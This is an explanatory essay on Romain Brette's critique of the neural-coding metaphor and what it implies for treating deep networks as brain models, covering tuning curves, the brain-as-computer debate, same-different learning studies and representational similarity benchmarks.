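# Romain Brette's critique of neural coding and what it implies for comparing artificial neural networks with brains

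## What does Brette argue against neural codes?

Neuroscientists often describe the brain in terms of communication. In this description, cells in the eye and ear turn light and sound into electrical signals, which carry a message about the world along nerves to later parts of the brain that read it and act on it. The rule that links a stimulus to the electrical activity it produces is called a *neural code*, and neuroscientists spend a good deal of their time searching for such codes. People who study artificial neural networks also say that units encode an edge or a face, so it is natural to compare a network with a brain by asking whether the two encode the same things.

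Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics in Paris who earlier studied how neurons produce electrical pulses and how animals locate sounds, thinks that this way of talking has misled neuroscience. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), he argued that coding cannot provide a valid basis for theories of brain function. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article in 2019 with 25 replies. In his 2026 book, *The Brain, In Theory*, he also criticizes other ideas borrowed from engineering, including the idea that one could program a brain.

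A *spike* is the electrical pulse, about a thousandth of a second long, that most neurons use to signal to one another, and a neuron's *firing rate* is the number of spikes it produces per second. To measure a *tuning curve*, an experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as the tilt of a bar on a screen, and plots the neuron's average firing rate at each value. A *deep network* is a computer program made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of numbers, its *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs, and the weights usually stay fixed after that. Brette notes in an excerpt from the book that connection strengths in a brain keep changing, along with everything else.

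### Three claims in one verb

Suppose a paper reports that a neuron in the visual cortex encodes the tilt of a bar. Brette finds three claims in that report. The first is about correspondence, that the firing changes with the tilt, so an experimenter who has the tuning curve can guess the tilt from the spikes. The second is about representation, that the firing stands for the tilt to some reader, presumably the rest of the brain. The third is about cause, that the firing produces the animal's percept or behaviour because it stands for the tilt.

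Brette does not dispute that a tuning curve is evidence of correspondence, but he objects that the word "code" leads people to assume the other two claims without further argument. In *Neural coding*, his answer to the replies, Brette (2019) traces this slip to the verbs. "Encode" can pass as a literal description of a measured correlation, but when an author adds that the brain "decodes" or "reads" the activity, the description has become a metaphor. A decoder, in the ordinary sense, turns a signal back into the original message, whereas the brain turns spikes into more spikes and eventually a movement, and no part of it turns them back into an angle.

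Correspondence is also easy to find. The cells that pace the heart fire faster when a person runs faster, so by this standard they encode running speed. Schultz and Gava (2019) hold in *Neural codes* that nobody can understand brains without information theory, and they reject the example as an unreasonable coding analysis. Brette replies that the dispute is about what makes a coding analysis reasonable.

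Other researchers have since made similar distinctions without sharing Brette's conclusion. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the ways in which neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers speak of representation. On the most permissive usage, common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Baker and colleagues think this usage has its purposes, but that it can't account for a representation being wrong. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side, although the visual system carries as much information about the scene as before. The usage also doesn't settle what a state is about. The firing of a cell in the primary visual cortex correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so on the permissive usage it represents all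 of them.

Inferring more than correspondence from neural activity has misled researchers in Brette's own field. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by the difference in loudness between the two ears. For decades, the accepted account was that certain brainstem neurons encode this difference by subtracting one ear's signal from the other's, since the firing of cells recorded there varied smoothly with it. In 2018, Franken, Joris and Smith found that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells. The neurons that project to other areas fire only briefly, and earlier studies had missed them. Brette blames the coding narrative for the error. That seems a little strong, since careful physiology within the same research tradition also uncovered it, but the case does show that cells' firing can correlate well with a property of sound even when the cells don't have the role assigned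 to them.

### The cone and the missing intensity

Brette first argues that most neural codes exist only within the experiment that revealed them. His clearest example is a single cone, a light-sensitive cell used in colour vision. An experimenter shines flashes of different wavelengths but equal intensity at the cone and records its electrical current. The current changes with wavelength, so the cone appears to encode wavelength.

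But the current also depends on the light's brightness. For example, a hypothetical cone might produce 0.10 units of current per unit of light at 560 nanometres (yellowish green) and 0.05 at 620 nanometres (orange-red).

| Wavelength | Intensity | Current |
|---|---|---|
| 560 nm | 100 | 10 |
| 620 nm | 100 | 5 |
| 620 nm | 200 | 10 |
| 560 nm | 50 | 5 |

An experimenter who uses only the top two rows can read the wavelength off the current without error. With all four rows, a current of 10 could come from the greenish light at intensity 100 or the reddish light at 200, and a current of 5 is just as ambiguous. The cone has not changed, but its current was a code for wavelength only because the experimenter held intensity fixed, and the current contains no information about that choice.

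*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that can quantify this loss. The *sensitivity* of a neural response *r* to a feature *s* is I(s; r) / H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before the response is known, and I(s; r) is how much knowing the response reduces that uncertainty. If the top two rows are equally likely, the uncertainty about wavelength is one bit and knowing the current removes all of it, so sensitivity is 1. If all four rows are equally likely, knowing the current removes none of the uncertainty, so sensitivity is 0.

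In a 1979 essay that Brette cites, Francis Crick made much the same point about what he called the "overwise neuron", a cell that scientists credit with more knowledge than its output can carry.

Colour vision needs more than one type of cone, and a second type can help distinguish lights that the first cannot, provided there is only one wavelength at a time. Suppose the second type produces 0.08 units of current at 560 nanometres and 0.01 at 620. The greenish light at 100 then gives the pair (10, 8) and the reddish light at 200 gives (10, 2), so the two cones together can tell them apart. This is why many neuroscientists speak of codes in populations of neurons rather than in single cells. But if both lights shine at once, the greenish at 50 and the reddish at 100, the currents add up to (10, 5), which a single light of some wavelength in between could also produce. Colour screens depend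 on this ambiguity. The two-cone code for wavelength, like the one-cone code, therefore holds only for a restricted set of stimuli.

This argument shows that a tuning curve measured while varying only one variable cannot establish what a neuron represents. A pattern of activity could still track a property across the conditions an animal meets in life, because some ambiguities never arise in nature. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a neural response that seems to track the ripeness of apples, but only because the experimenters used a variety in which the ripe apples are red. They propose varying colour and ripeness separately to see which of the two the response follows. They also ask for evidence that the rest of the brain uses the response. A neuroscientist who does all this has answered much of Brette's first argument, at least for the features tested.

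### Information for whom?

Brette's second argument is that even if every such test succeeded, and some group of neurons tracked wavelength whatever else happened, the animal would still learn nothing from their activity. A code is informative only to someone who knows what it refers to. A current of 10 means 560 nanometres to someone who has the table and knows what a nanometre is. The experimenter has both, having chosen the light and recorded the current, but the animal has only the activity. Brette argues in his blog series *What is computational neuroscience?* that if something else had caused the same activity, the organism would never know. Adding a stage to interpret the code doesn't help, because that stage would already need to know what the code refers to, and the same problem would recur without end.

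Sensory adaptation is an example of this difficulty. Many sensory neurons fire less and less when a stimulus stays the same, and researchers have described this as a way to transmit more information. Brette points out that the receiver gains information only if it can account for how the code has changed. The experimenter knows how it has changed, but the cells at the other end of the nerve have no independent access to the stimulus and would have to compensate exactly for the change.

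Codes are also limited in what they can express, because a set of firing rates is a list of values with no structure. If one neuron fires for a frog, one for a fly and one for "to the left of", all three fire both when the frog is to the left of the fly and when the fly is to the left of the frog. A fourth neuron for "frog to the left of fly" would distinguish the two scenes, but its firing would be just one more value, with nothing in it that connects it to frogs. Two commentators, Lehky and Sereno, suggested looking at relations between the responses of whole populations of neurons. Brette replies that such relations exist, but that the observer is the one who notices them. In his words, the responses "do not represent the relation, they only instantiate it".

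The argument about relations seems too quick. An ordinary computer's memory is also a list of values, and it stores relations of any complexity because the programs that use the list treat different positions in it differently. Brette can say that the program, rather than the list, represents the relations. That is close to his own positive view, but it is a weaker conclusion than the claim that codes cannot represent relations, since codes could still do so as part of a larger process.

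Brette also criticises one of the field's most respected ideas, Horace Barlow's 1961 proposal that sensory neurons code efficiently by removing redundancy. Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to be equally bright, so a nerve that reported each point separately would waste capacity. An efficient code transmits only what the receiver could not have predicted from the rest of the signal. Brette sees a paradox in this. If the code is perfectly efficient, no part of the signal predicts any other part, and the signal looks like noise, much as a well-compressed file does to someone without the program that unpacks it. But the regularities that the code removes were the animal's evidence that the world contains surfaces and objects, so the more efficient the code, the less its receiver can learn from it. The paradox is strongest for a perfectly efficient code and a receiver that starts with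 no knowledge. Real eyes remove only some redundancy, and a brain that evolved together with its eyes need not start with no knowledge, although someone then has to explain what the built-in knowledge consists of.

Brette argues that information for an animal consists of laws that relate its sensations to one another and to its actions, and that perception builds a model out of such laws. His example is an iguana that hears a frog. If the frog sits to the right, its croak reaches the right ear first and the left ear a moment later, so the two signals obey the law S_L(t) = S_R(t − d), where d is the delay. The law holds whatever the frog sings. The delay shrinks to zero as the iguana turns towards the frog and grows again as it turns away. All of this is available to the iguana, which has two ears and can move its head. It doesn't need a table that pairs delays with positions in a space it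 has never seen from outside. For the iguana, the frog's being over there means that the iguana's sensations follow this law and change in this way when it moves.

A defender of codes will ask where in the iguana the law resides, if not in a pattern of neural activity. In *Modest and immodest neural codes*, Cao and Rathkopf (2019) make the related point that Brette's arguments work against the immodest codes that neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study, but not against modest codes that neurons may learn for themselves. They also warn that modest codes will probably explain only a limited amount. The iguana's delay could well be a modest code, because cells can pick up regularities in their own inputs without having a concept of a frog.

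### The bureaucratic model

Brette's third argument concerns cause and time. He argues that brain and environment form a loop, whereas the coding view describes a one-way sequence in which a stimulus produces a code, another area decodes it, and an action follows. What we see affects where our eyes move, which changes what we see next, and neurons are active even without a stimulus. He also objects to treating a firing rate as something one brain area passes to another. A rate depends on the period over which spikes are counted, which the experimenter usually chooses, whereas each spike has its effect when it arrives and is then gone.

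Some commentators replied that experiments can settle questions of cause by intervening. For example, stimulating the visual cortex changes what the subject sees. Brette answers with the example of a parking lot that has ten spaces for twelve employees. Those who arrive early always find a space, and any latecomer who decides to come earlier will find one too, so both observation and intervention support the conclusion that arriving early causes an employee to find a space. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, but if they all do, two people will still be left without a space. The causal claim is true of each employee, all else being equal, but it is useless for understanding the parking lot.

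Brette sums up the coding picture as a "bureaucratic model of the brain". In this model, an official receives an image, fills in the form marked "orientation" and passes it on. The next official reads the form at some unspecified later time, applies the rules and fills in another form. Reading a form does not alter it, nobody acts without a form, and feedback can only mean that a superior orders a change to a form. Brette asks what the orientation official should do when there is no bar in the image, or the sound location official when there are two sounds. In a real office, the case would be sent elsewhere. He also asks who coordinates the superiors when several send instructions to the same official.

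This criticism applies to many textbook diagrams, but it is less secure as an argument against codes in general. Two of the commentators, Barack and Jaegle, observed that a system can form a loop overall even if the relation between each pair of its parts runs one way. Engineers often build such systems. In a thermostat, for example, a sensor encodes room temperature in a voltage, which helps control the temperature. Brette's best answer is empirical. A sensor works because its output has a stable relation to the quantity it measures, but most sensory neurons have no such relation to a stimulus, since they adapt and their spikes vary even when the stimulus is constant. He cites the stretch reflex, in which a sensory neuron responds when a muscle lengthens and excites a second neuron that makes the muscle contract. The dynamics of the circuit and the muscle together can explain why the muscle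 settles at a stable length, so we don't need to find a code for length or a cell that subtracts.

### Gallistel's sums, and what Brette keeps

The psychologist Charles Gallistel thinks that brains do subtract. In *Our understanding of neural codes rests on Shannon's foundations* (2019), he starts from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal informs by narrowing down a set of possible messages. The brain's structure determines the possible messages, and many of them are quantities such as distances, directions and durations. His example is an animal that steers by the sun. If its food lies due east, at a compass bearing of 90 degrees, and the sun is at 130, the animal must fly 40 degrees to the left of the sun. Later, when the sun is at 170, it must fly 80 degrees to the left. An animal that had memorised "40 degrees left of the sun" would miss the food. Gallistel reasons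 that the brain must therefore subtract the sun's position from the desired course, which requires having both angles in some encoded form.

Brette replies, correctly, that all the evidence here comes from behaviour and shows at most that the animal acts as if it subtracted. But Gallistel's case is harder to explain without a code than the stretch reflex. In the reflex, the muscle can be sensed throughout, whereas here the food is out of sight, so something in an animal heading for 90 degrees must differ from the same animal heading for 120. That difference has to last through the flight and combine properly with the sun's changing position. Brette argues against calling it a code but has no worked-out account of what it is instead.

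Brette concedes that one may treat sensory transduction as a problem of communication. For an animal to respond to light at all, its receptors must translate the light into a biological signal such as an ionic current, so it makes sense to ask about noise and redundancy, or about how well a cone's current transmits the light that falls on the cone. The same goes, with some care, for the optic nerve, a narrow channel through which most of what the eye picks up has to pass. Brette does not extend this concession to properties of things. If "tree" is a category that minds construct, there is no tree-property in the world to transmit, and it makes little sense to ask how the brain encodes it.

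Brette argues that brains have representations but that these are not encodings. Many commentators took him to be denying that brains represent anything, and others regretted that he had not gone that far. A cat that hears a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second can turn its eyes to the source after the sound has stopped. Feedback from present stimuli alone cannot explain this, because the cat's behaviour depends on the location of the source, which no current sensation provides. Brette wants to keep the word "representation" for this dependence on abstract properties and on what might happen next. Following the philosopher Mark Bickhard, he suggests that the brain represents by anticipating the interactions open to the animal, which makes representation something the brain does over time rather than an item stored in it for later reading. He acknowledges that this view raises more questions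 than it answers, but he thinks the coding metaphor faces the same questions and hides them.

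## Is a deep network a model of the brain because it can do what the brain does?

Deep networks can name the objects in a photograph, transcribe speech and play board games, often as well as people or better. Their units and weights also look a little like neurons and synapses, the connections between neurons. These similarities make it natural to conclude that a network that can do what a brain does is a model of how the brain does it. An argument in Brette's book bears on this inference, although he directs it at a related one, that the brain is a computer because of what network models can do.

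### Someone has to choose the weights

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of units that are either on (1) or off (0). Each unit turns on if the weighted total of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The table shows a unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1.

| Inputs | Total | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | off | on |
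| 1 and 0 | 1 | off | on |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | on | on |

With a threshold of 1.5 the unit computes the logical function AND, and with 0.5 it computes OR. Nothing in the unit selects the threshold. If a third unit receives the OR unit's output with weight 1 and the AND unit's output with weight −1, and has a threshold of 0.5, it turns on only when the two original inputs differ. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of this kind can compute any logical function, provided that someone chooses the right weights and thresholds.

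Brette argues that this universality depends on distinguishing variables (the on-off states of the units) from parameters (the weights and thresholds). Variables change according to the laws of the model, while the modeller can set parameters to any value but keeps them fixed while the model runs. Nobody makes this distinction in a brain, so synaptic strengths, which keep changing, are variables too.

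For Brette, a computer needs a way for a user to give it instructions. A disorganised pile of transistors could compute any function if someone wired it up correctly, but nobody would call the pile a computer. Someone with miraculous surgical skill might be able to rewire a cat's brain so that the cat played chess, but the cat can't do this to itself, because its synapses change according to their own rules. Evolution doesn't program the cat either, because the genome contains no list of synaptic weights and natural selection works on random changes that aren't directed at a goal.

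Brette concludes that the universality of network models does not make the brain a computer. One can extend the argument to deep networks. If a network can do almost anything with suitable weights, then its success at a particular task is weak evidence that a brain does the task in the same way. This seems right, but some networks may still be good models for other reasons.

### Is the brain a computer on another definition?

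Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and AI, think the dispute over whether the brain is a computer is a matter of definition. They argue that computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function. This excludes a thrown ball, which can only follow its own path. They count the brain as a computer because a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program given enough time, and because real neural circuits can presumably do whatever artificial ones can. On this definition the brain is literally a computer, although it works nothing like a laptop.

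Brette replied in *Brains as Computers* (2022) that the words "can in theory" hide the requirement that a computer be programmable. Without that requirement, the pile of components would count as a computer too. His reply succeeds against the argument from neural circuits, but not so well against the person with pencil and paper, who does take instructions. In the same article he granted that an educated person who follows a procedure for multiplication might "literally and trivially" be a computer, although the person's brain is not. In the book, he denies that even a person can literally be one. The earlier position seems better because it allows that people can calculate and leaves open the question Brette cares about, whether seeing and moving also consist of unconscious calculations.

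The philosopher Corey Maley also thinks that brains are literally computers, but for a different reason. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022) defines a computer as a mechanism that manipulates representations and is sensitive only to the physical properties that do the representing. A digital circuit can represent the number 86 by a row of high and low voltages, and an analog circuit can represent it by 86 volts. Changing those voltages in the right way is computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not. A computer in this sense need not be programmable or universal. Maley's biological example is a moth whose auditory neurons fire faster as the sound of a bat gets louder. The moth's neural circuits use the firing rate to select between steering away from a distant bat and flying erratically to escape a close one.

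Maley's definition avoids the argument about programming, but it requires the firing rate to be a representation, which Brette disputes in his argument about codes. It also places a strict condition on the mechanism. *Brains as Computers* quotes Tony Bell's observation that engineers design a computer so that its physical set-up does not interfere with its logic, whereas the brain has no such separation. If Bell is right, much of the brain may fail Maley's test. Maley could accept that result, since he wants the claim that the brain computes to be refutable by evidence.

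### Laws, algorithms and gears

A program can model something that isn't a computer, as weather forecasts show, so Brette's distinction between an algorithm and a model matters more for deep networks than the definition of a computer. In *Brains as Computers*, an algorithm is a finite set of elementary operations in a certain order, whereas the planets move according to laws without going through a list of steps. Brette classes deep learning models as algorithms because they turn an input into an output by applying one simple function after another. He also classes *backpropagation* as an algorithm, the usual way to train a network by working out how much each weight contributed to the error. He contrasts these algorithms with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which state laws that the voltage and other physical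 variables obey.

An algorithm can simulate the law a neuron follows even though the neuron does not run the algorithm. As a simple example, suppose that a neuron's voltage V above the resting level decays according to dV/dt = −V/τ, where τ is 10 milliseconds. If V starts at 10 millivolts, it will be about 9.05 after one millisecond and 8.19 after two. A program can approximate this by subtracting a tenth of V every millisecond, which gives 9 and then 8.1. With a two-millisecond step, it would subtract a fifth and give 8. These steps belong to the program, not to the membrane, whose voltage changes continuously.

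Brette accepts that some models of brain function are algorithms, but he asks anyone who says the brain runs one to identify its elementary operations in the brain. A deep network's layers and weighted sums would need biological counterparts, and the network's success at a task does not show that the brain has them.

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply that step-by-step descriptions can still capture a system whose parts all affect one another. Networks that update in discrete steps can approximate continuous systems with feedback, and deep learning researchers have used such networks to model handwriting, speech and the running of humanoid robots. They also think Brette confuses the structure of a concept with the structure of what it describes, because the mechanism behind a code need not run in one direction.

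Brette answers with an advertisement for public transport in Greater Manchester, which showed three interlocking gears under a slogan about making the city work together. Each gear touched the other two, so none could turn. If the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise and the third clockwise, but the third also touches the first, so they cannot both turn clockwise. Any two of the gears could turn without the third. A set of gears can turn only if all touching pairs can turn in opposite directions at once, which depends on the whole arrangement.

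This example shows why studying one pair of components can mislead. It is less effective against Barack and Jaegle's point about approximation, because a program that follows the contacts one step at a time, as the reasoning above did, also shows that the gears are stuck, provided it includes every contact. For deep networks, the example is a reason to be wary of models that leave out connections the brain has. Many image-recognition networks are *feedforward*, meaning that signals pass only from lower layers to higher ones, whereas the visual cortex has extensive feedback. That is a fault in particular networks, and researchers can build others with feedback.

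### The case for deep networks

The best defence of deep networks as brain models avoids the inference that Brette's argument undermines. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers, Richards and colleagues (2022) point out that systems built very differently from the brain can predict human behaviour, so a model should agree with the brain at several levels, from behaviour to neural activity. They also warn against testing the latest engineered network without a clear hypothesis about the brain.

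Doerig and colleagues borrow their framework from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a core of assumptions, which scientists hold fixed, and a belt of more specific hypotheses, which they test. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, for example, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they gave up the laws. The core of *neuroconnectionism* is that artificial networks are the best way to understand the brain's computations, representations and learning. The claim that a particular feedforward network models human vision belongs to the belt. Tiny changes to an image can fool such a network without fooling a person. Doerig and colleagues take this as a sign that the network lacks some mechanism that people have, rather than as a refutation of the whole approach.

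Deep networks also allow experiments that would be impossible in a brain. A researcher can change a network's architecture, its training data, its training objective or the rule that updates its weights, hold the other three fixed and see whether the network becomes more like a brain. To test whether feedback matters, they can remove the feedback connections and measure what the network loses. The networks start from images or sounds rather than from features that a human chose, and researchers can compare them with children as well as adults. For example, the performance of networks trained to classify and caption pictures helps predict the order in which children learn words, even after allowing for how common the words are.

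Universality causes a difficulty here too, because if some network can match any given behaviour, it is hard to see what could count against the programme's core. Doerig and colleagues answer that scientists should judge a programme by whether it keeps making new predictions that turn out to be correct. That standard is reasonable, but it supports only a modest conclusion. They describe networks as a language for expressing theories of the brain, and a language can be useful without resembling its subject. Differential equations are useful in the same way, and Brette could argue that models built from them will explain more.

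A more recent defence requires even less resemblance. *The New Associationism* (2026) sets aside whether human brains contain anything like a deep network and looks for lessons in the general structure of learning in today's AI. Brette's complaints about circuits and elementary operations don't apply to this version, so the defence depends entirely on whether training is like learning.

### Does training answer the objection?

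Nobody picks the weights of a modern network one by one, as someone must in the AND and OR example. Training changes each weight w by a rule such as

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L, the *loss*, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones and η sets the size of the change. Each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If we treat the network and its training as one system, the weights are variables that follow a law, much as Brette says synapses are. His objection to arbitrary changes therefore does not apply to the weights of a trained network, though it still applies to the things that engineers set by hand, including L itself.

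A deep network still differs from a brain in three ways. Engineers choose the network's objective, whereas no user sets an animal's goals. Training usually ends before the network is put to use, but an animal keeps learning as it acts. *Brains as Computers* also emphasises that an organism continuously produces its own structure, including its synapses. A network does not build or repair the chips it runs on. The point about self-production is Brette's, and the other two extend his remarks about users and parameters.

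A model should not have to share all of these features. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, Brette's own example of a proper model, produce no membrane and treat the neuron's supply of ion channels as constant, although a living cell keeps replacing them. They would fail if self-production were required. It is better to require that a model share the features on which its explanation depends.

Neuroconnectionists often explain a brain area's responses by saying that learning with a certain objective, on certain inputs, leads to such responses. For this to explain anything about the brain, something in the brain's history must act as the objective and something must act as the learning rule. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that standard backpropagation is not biologically plausible and that it is unclear which aspects of training correspond to evolution and which to learning within a lifetime.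 For most work on vision, these gaps seem more serious than the lack of self-production. That ranking matters less to someone who wants to know why an animal has goals at all, since a network whose goal came from an engineer does not address that question.

### Same or different

In his article on coding, Brette also argues that codes cannot represent relations. He cites *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) as evidence that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, cannot be trained to judge whether two shapes are the same. This judgement is a larger version of the one made by the unit that detects whether two inputs differ, so weights that make it must exist for some network, and the question is whether training finds them.

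Ricci and colleagues' findings are weaker than Brette's summary of them. They gave a network images of small black-and-white patterns and trained it to report either whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, or whether any two were identical. The network learned the first task quickly in every run. It learned the second in only some runs, and with larger images, more than half of the runs had not risen above chance after 20 million examples. Ricci and colleagues suspected that even the successful networks had learned features for particular arrangements of the patterns rather than the rule. In follow-up work, they found no transfer to new objects, whereas newborn ducklings can learn sameness from a single example.

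Some networks have done better since 2018. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that networks trained from scratch on squiggly outlines do no better than chance. But a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate any part of an image to any other, did far better if it had first learned to match pictures with captions. After further training on the outlines, it averaged 97.8 per cent on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, none of which were included in that further training. When the further training used photographs instead, the same network scored 50 per cent on the outlines, which is no better than guessing.

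Convolutional networks can learn the relation as well, without any change to their design. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained the architectures that had failed earlier on ten versions of the task, each with a different type of shape. Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights φ to minimise the total loss Σ Lₜ(φ) over all the tasks t. *Meta-learning* instead adjusts the starting weights θ to minimise Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)), the loss after a small learning step of size α on each task. On the same images, ordinary training left the networks close to chance on most tasks, whereas a six-layer network with meta-learning was almost perfect. When they held one task back and tested the meta-trained network on it, accuracy was about 95 per cent for seven of the ten tasks and lower for the rest.

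These results refute the claim that convolutional networks cannot be trained to make the judgement, but they fit Brette's point about universality. The same architecture failed or succeeded depending on how the researchers chose its weights, so we can infer little about what the network will do from the architecture alone.

Newer systems can also handle relations between relations. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave models two pictures with the same nonsense label and a shared pattern, such as small-large-small. The models then chose which of two more pictures should get the label, one with new objects in the same pattern or one with the old objects in a different pattern. Young children tend to choose the familiar objects, and adults the pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time. The smaller Claude Haiku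 4.5 chose it 43 per cent of the time, or 100 per cent when told to think step by step. When the pattern depended on equal numbers of objects, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 82.5 per cent.

Minegishi and colleagues also looked inside models whose weights are public. The early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and the later layers by their pattern, and a model's direct answer depended on which grouping prevailed. The researchers could shift that answer by altering the activity of particular components in the later layers. But when the models reasoned step by step, they reached the same answer without depending on those components, so even a single network can have more than one mechanism for the same ability.

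## What does it show when a network's activity matches activity in the cortex?

A network that recognises objects as well as a person does may still do it differently, so neuroscientists also compare activity inside the network with activity in the brain. In a typical experiment, they show the same photographs to a network and to a person or monkey. They record the activity of the network's units and of the *inferior temporal cortex* (IT), a late stage of the visual system that helps recognise objects. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that a good model of biological intelligence has to match an animal's brain activity as well as its behaviour. They propose that the model's activity should differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

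### Two ways to compare

Nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron. An *encoding model* deals with this by predicting each neuron's response from many units at once. Let xᵢ be the list of unit activities for image i, and yᵢ the neuron's firing rate. The researcher finds the weights w that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|²

over a set of training images. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the fit less dependent on accidents of the training images. The researcher then predicts the neuron's rate for new images, ŷⱼ = w·xⱼ, and scores the network by the correlation between predicted and actual rates. A neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the score by the highest correlation that the noise allows.

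*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares a network with a brain without matching units to neurons. For each system, the researcher calculates the distance between its responses xᵢ and xⱼ to each pair of images, for example as d(i, j) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and puts these distances in a matrix. The score is the correlation between the two matrices. It is high when pairs of images that produce similar activity in one system also produce similar activity in the other.

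Both methods can give a perfect score to systems that respond to different things. Suppose one system responds only to shape and the other only to texture, and images A, B and C have values of 0, 1 and 3 for both shape and texture. Now add an image D, with A's shape (0) and C's texture (3).

| Pair | Distance in the shape system | Distance in the texture system |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
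| A and C | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 |
| A and D | 0 | 3 |
| B and D | 1 | 2 |
| C and D | 3 | 0 |

Over the first three pairs, the distances agree exactly and the correlation is 1. Over all six, the correlation falls to about −0.33, even though neither system has changed.

An encoding model has the same weakness. If the texture system is a network and the shape system is a neuron, a weight of 1 predicts the neuron's responses to A, B and C perfectly. It also predicts the response to a new image whose shape and texture are both 2, so testing on new images won't reveal the problem if shape and texture vary together in those images too. For D, the model predicts a response of 3, but the neuron's response is 0. Pohl and colleagues distinguish a response's sensitivity to a feature from its *invariance* to other features. Images A, B and C show that both systems are sensitive to something that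 varies across the images, but only an image like D can show that one of them is invariant to texture.

### Whose relations are they?

RSA compares the kind of relations between population responses that Lehky and Sereno recommended to Brette. They called codes made of such relations "intrinsic", in contrast to tuning curves, which describe a neuron by reference to something outside the animal. Most decoding methods likewise need an external label for each neuron, such as the location to which it responds most strongly. An earlier study of monkeys, *Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons*, instead used multidimensional scaling, which starts from the firing rates alone and places stimuli with similar responses close together on a map. This map is computed from distances between responses, the same kind of data that RSA uses.

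Brette objected that only an observer notices these relations. A monkey's brain responds to image A at one time and to image C at another, and the distance between the two responses appears only in the researcher's matrix. If this is right, a network's matrix can match a brain's even if neither system uses the relations in it. This last step extends Brette's argument, which was about neurons and not about comparing them with networks.

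Brette comes closest to the issue when he describes his former field in *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), a Brain Inspired podcast interview about his book. Some researchers thought that individual neurons encode particular sound locations, and others thought that the average activity of each side of the brain encodes location. Both groups had the same data, in which the average varied with location and individual neurons responded in very different ways. Brette thought they were arguing like lawyers. He wanted them to ask what the neurons' activity does next, such as how it helps turn the head.

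A defender of RSA can reply that distances matter to an animal even if nothing in its brain measures them. If A and C produce almost the same activity in IT, then areas that get their input from IT can't reliably treat the two images differently. These distances therefore limit the distinctions that the rest of the brain could draw. I think this refutes the view that the relations exist only for the observer, but it doesn't show which of the available distinctions the brain actually draws.

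### The case against benchmarks

Few ordinary photographs are like D, because something shaped like an elephant usually has an elephant's skin. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) think that this correlation undermines most of the evidence that deep networks see as we do. They distinguish controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one property of the images to test a hypothesis, from experiments that only measure how well a network predicts responses to varied images. A network can predict these responses well without sharing the brain's mechanisms, just as a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock that works in an entirely different way.

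Their main target is Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict the behaviour and brain activity of people and monkeys. One of its datasets comes from two macaques that viewed thousands of images in which the size, position and orientation of objects varied systematically. Brain-Score averages over these variations and gives each network one number for the whole set. Another dataset comes from controlled behavioural experiments that used 17 image manipulations, including a comparison of photographs with line drawings. Brain-Score averages over those too, so a network can do badly on the manipulation that matters most and still get a good score.

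Bowers and colleagues also describe networks that match the brain for the wrong reason. In one set of experiments, researchers added small patches to photographs. They used the position of a patch to indicate the object's category, and chose the positions so that the distances between categories resembled those in the cortex. A network that had learned to rely on the patches could match IT about as well as one trained on ordinary photographs. This is the shape and texture example with real recordings, and it shows that a network can get a good RSA score while classifying objects in a way that no animal does.

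People and neural networks can also differ in how much they rely on shape and texture to recognise objects. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the shape about 22 per cent of the time. Training it on images with scrambled textures raised that to about 81 per cent, so its preference for texture came largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

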